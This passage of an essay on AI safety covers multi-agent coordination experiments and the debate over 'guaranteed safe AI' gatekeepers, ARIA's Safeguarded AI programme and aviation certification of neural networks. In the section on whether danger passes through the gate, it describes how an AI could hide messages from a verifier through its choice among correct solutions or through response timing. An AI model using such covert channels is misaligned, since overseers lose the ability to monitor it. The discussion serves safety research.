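The agents failed in different ways. In the computing scenarios, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, agents often offered patients a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Letting agents exchange messages did not help in the clinic, and Opus 5 teams did better there without messaging.

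Separate agents can do better than coordinators when given explicit instructions. When they were told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, success in the clinic rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators. Those instructions were specific to the clinic, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be nobody able to give them where people's agents meet by chance.

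In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed team orders, but it reached that agent's working context in time in only 47% to 67%. The team's design assumed that agents read their messages before acting, but nothing enforced this.

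Paliskara and colleagues then had the ordering software block checkout until the agent had read every message. When they reran orders that had failed, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. A rule like this is small enough to check exhaustively, since it depends only on whether any message is unread. But it doesn't cover what the agent does after reading. In the original runs, even when the request was in the agent's context, the order met it only 56% to 68% of the time.

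## Is decomposition into checkable pieces a realistic strategy?

The rule that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages was a small, checkable gate in front of an agent that nobody could check. Some researchers want to use such gates to make far more capable AI safe. The AI could propose anything, but a proposal would take effect only if it came with a proof of safety that a simple, trusted program had checked.

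In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed starting with simple devices, such as sensors and processors, that provably meet their specifications, and combining them into larger systems with proofs of their own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) brought this and several related proposals into one framework. The framework combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI or its output meets the specification, or puts a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

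The check of the delivery robot had all three parts, but the framework's examples, which include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, are far more ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
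| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Most of the exhaustive checks in earlier sections reach level 9, a sound limit on the probability of failure, but the specifications they check against are only at level 3. The verifier therefore already works for small systems, and most of the criticism concerns the world model and the specification.

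### A useful part or a replacement?

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Checks of small pieces could be useful evidence in one, but it is a much stronger claim that they could replace other evidence about a general model, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour or monitoring after release.

The critics accept that the checks are useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, calls verification an important part of a portfolio of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio that includes ordinary testing, but they argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems and that their own approach may be necessary.

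*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) defends the framework as worth serious investment, but not as a solution to all AI risk. In the comments, someone who works on the approach describes it as several imperfect layers of protection and admits that this makes "guaranteed safe" a misnomer.

A proof about the gate could replace evidence about the model behind it only if the danger has to pass through the gate, someone can specify the harm, and the world model is accurate enough. People would also have to choose the gated system over an ungated one.

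### Does the danger pass through the gate?

Neither side expects to verify a large model's weights. Hatfield-Dodds calls them "completely intractable to reason about", and Ammann largely agrees. In a comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro explains that the AI may perform any computation, as long as it delivers a solution and a proof for the gate to check.

One of Omohundro's examples is a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. This protection works no matter which AI or person designed the sequence.

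However, an approved output can carry information that the gate doesn't check. If an AI writes a provably correct program and can choose between two equally good wordings in 1,000 places, its choices could encode 1,000 bits, enough for a hidden message of 125 characters. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the answer or refuse, which is one bit per question, although 20 questions would still allow about a million messages. One commenter suggests limiting the total number of bits, and points out that an AI could also signal through how long it takes to answer.

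Most engineering tasks have many correct solutions, so designers would need a tie-breaking rule, such as accepting only the shortest program. Proving that a program is the shortest can be far harder than proving it correct. Ammann therefore also allows a weaker requirement that limits how much information the AI's choice of solution can carry.

People can also bypass the gate. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a trivial loop can turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent, because anyone can write a program that asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer. Omohundro acknowledges in a comment that small models running on phones may be able to cause harm, and calls for infrastructure that a powerful AI cannot subvert. A gate in a DNA machine would stop any AI from misusing that machine, but an attacker could still use a machine without one.

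Conversation has no such gate, and Ammann rules out using the approach for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The approach is meant for systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, so it would have to replace conversation with narrower uses rather than make conversation safe.

### Can anyone write down the harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the world. Forbidding only advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful raises the same problem about beliefs as specifying honesty does. Learning the specification from human feedback is also difficult, because most kinds of data fit several different goals, no matter how much is collected. A system that is good at optimising may then exploit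 any difference between the specification and what people meant.

They propose specifying less, at the level of the whole system. A collision, for example, is easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly. Ammann similarly proposes marking the states a system must not enter, without trying to formalise human preferences.

A backup controller can make the specification even simpler. In the *black-box simplex* design, the system checks before each action only that a simple backup could still bring it to safety afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe. If the delivery robot's backup were "drive to the charger", it would take over at D, before the robot could strand itself by going on to E. Each check covers only the next step or two, but it relies on a correct model of which states the backup can recover from.

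The dispute over DNA machines shows that the difficulty of verification depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds understood the 2023 proposal to require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine only has to check a list of approved sequences. That check is easy to verify, but the biosafety board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and the machine cannot make a new one until the board approves it.

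Ammann suggests a test between these two. For each protein that a virus encodes, a model would work out whether that protein could interact with a protein on the surface of a human cell and let the virus in. If no protein could, the virus cannot infect a human cell. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover toxins or viruses that attack crops.

People can specify many particular harms, sometimes by accepting a rule that is too strict, and checks for those harms are useful. But such checks could replace other evidence about a general model only if the specification covered every serious harm the model could cause, and none of these proposals provides one that does.

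### Is the world model accurate enough?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and that this time might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong and why.

In a passage that Ammann quotes, Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars to make a similar point. Engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would work as designed, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson also argues that proofs about the physical world would need detailed data about its starting conditions.

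Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The model may allow many outcomes that the real system can't produce, but if it allows every outcome the system can produce, a proof that covers everything the model allows also covers what the system actually does.

In a comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to think such models can be both sound and informative. For example, if the delivery robot's model lets the wheels slip any number of times, the model is sound with respect to slipping, but the only safe policy is never to leave the charger. If the model allows at most one slip per trip, the repaired policy is safe, because the robot reaches D with two battery levels left and needs at most two to get back. But then someone has to show that the wheels never slip twice on one trip.

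Designers can allow for some error in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, this is only 37% for 1,000 steps. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. That makes each proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps still give only 37%, unless people use what they learn along the way to improve the model.

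The paper also replies, less convincingly, that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model may be impossible for people to audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

Another argument for using a world model is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but the assumptions could still be false. The direct analysis that Hatfield-Dodds prefers would also make them explicit.

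Both sides like having a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds adds that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A monitor is useful if the guarantee is conditional, because it checks whether the condition holds, but safety then depends on the monitor detecting the problem in time.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs that start from the physics of the devices.

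How well the world model can match reality depends on the domain. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic behaviour does not dominate. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do.

### Would anyone choose the checked system?

Hatfield-Dodds expects hand-checkable software to lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The gate avoids part of this objection because the AI behind it can still be a large network. But a gated system has to refuse whenever it cannot find a proof, even when its answer is right. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work could pass such a gate.

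Dalrymple and colleagues expect the costs to fall over time, because developers could reuse a world model and specification for each new AI system, whereas they have to repeat tests every time. Proofs could also help companies or governments that distrust one another, since each could check a proof for itself. Ammann adds that many narrow applications, produced by the same general process, could together cover a wide range of uses.

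In reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show why it matters. This is a good argument against using the checks as a replacement, because a verified power-grid controller provides no evidence about a general assistant, though it doesn't undermine the case for verifying the power grid.

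### A change of direction at ARIA

ARIA, a British government research agency, has been testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In an early description of the programme, ARIA promised a "gatekeeper" that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It planned to demonstrate the approach in real applications and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

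In November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme abandoned an £18 million award for specialised machine learning. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the award was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive without it. The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

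ARIA then also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, these applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. When ARIA made this plan, it assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but it later concluded that events had disproved this.

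Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the new programme thesis, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether people would choose the checked system, and it comes from the proposal's own supporters. Unchecked systems spread before anyone could show that a gated one was good enough to replace them.

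ARIA's current call funds teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about the attacker. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each verified system, so ARIA uses the proofs alongside testing.

### Have cheaper proofs changed anyone's mind?

AI-written proofs, such as those for the 123 software libraries, have made verification much easier. This has changed the priorities of the approach's supporters more than their arguments. In an early 2025 comment, Omohundro predicted that new reasoning models would soon make verified software and hardware widely available, and maintained that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal methods. By November, Dalrymple hoped that AI would make it faster and cheaper to secure critical systems, and suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

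In the 2026 thesis, Ammann moves closer to the critics on one point, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds had identified the same difficulty two years earlier. The programme is now developing tools to help with these audits, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions.

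In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds welcomed AI-written verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds still called the guaranteed safe AI agenda "vaporware", but hoped a demonstration would prove this wrong. Verified libraries are not such a demonstration, because the disputed cases involve AI acting in the physical world.

The programme also needs other evidence about general models, because it relies on them to help write both specifications and proofs. Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

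### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have started working out what evidence they need for neural networks. They grade aircraft software by how much harm a failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for those that do not affect safety.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration and Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, have agreed on how to show that one small network meets the agency's rules. The network suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore, and is classed as level D. The evidence listed in the paper consists of the network's design and operating limits, its training data and process, and test results, and does not include an exhaustive check.

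Better measures of coverage would be useful to regulators. Tests of ordinary aircraft software have to exercise the different parts of the code. A neural network can meet that requirement with a single test, because every input makes all its neurons compute something. For a network with few input variables, running it on every combination of rounded input values, as Jia and Rinard did, would be a much more meaningful test.

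The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also cautious. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first exclude networks from levels A and B, and accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples. They expected an international standard in mid-2026 that would cover only levels C and D. EASA is considering formal analysis of networks as a possible form of evidence. In June 2026, it announced proposed guidance that extends the scope to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

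In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for several kinds of evidence together, including representative data, robustness tests, a realistic role for people, and monitoring after deployment. Verification is one part of this evidence, so it would not replace the rest, even for a narrow network.

The same paper does accept the reasoning behind the gatekeeper for one kind of system, the AI tools that aviation organisations use. If something else fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. A tool whose output people rely on for safety without such a check should have to meet requirements that match the risk.
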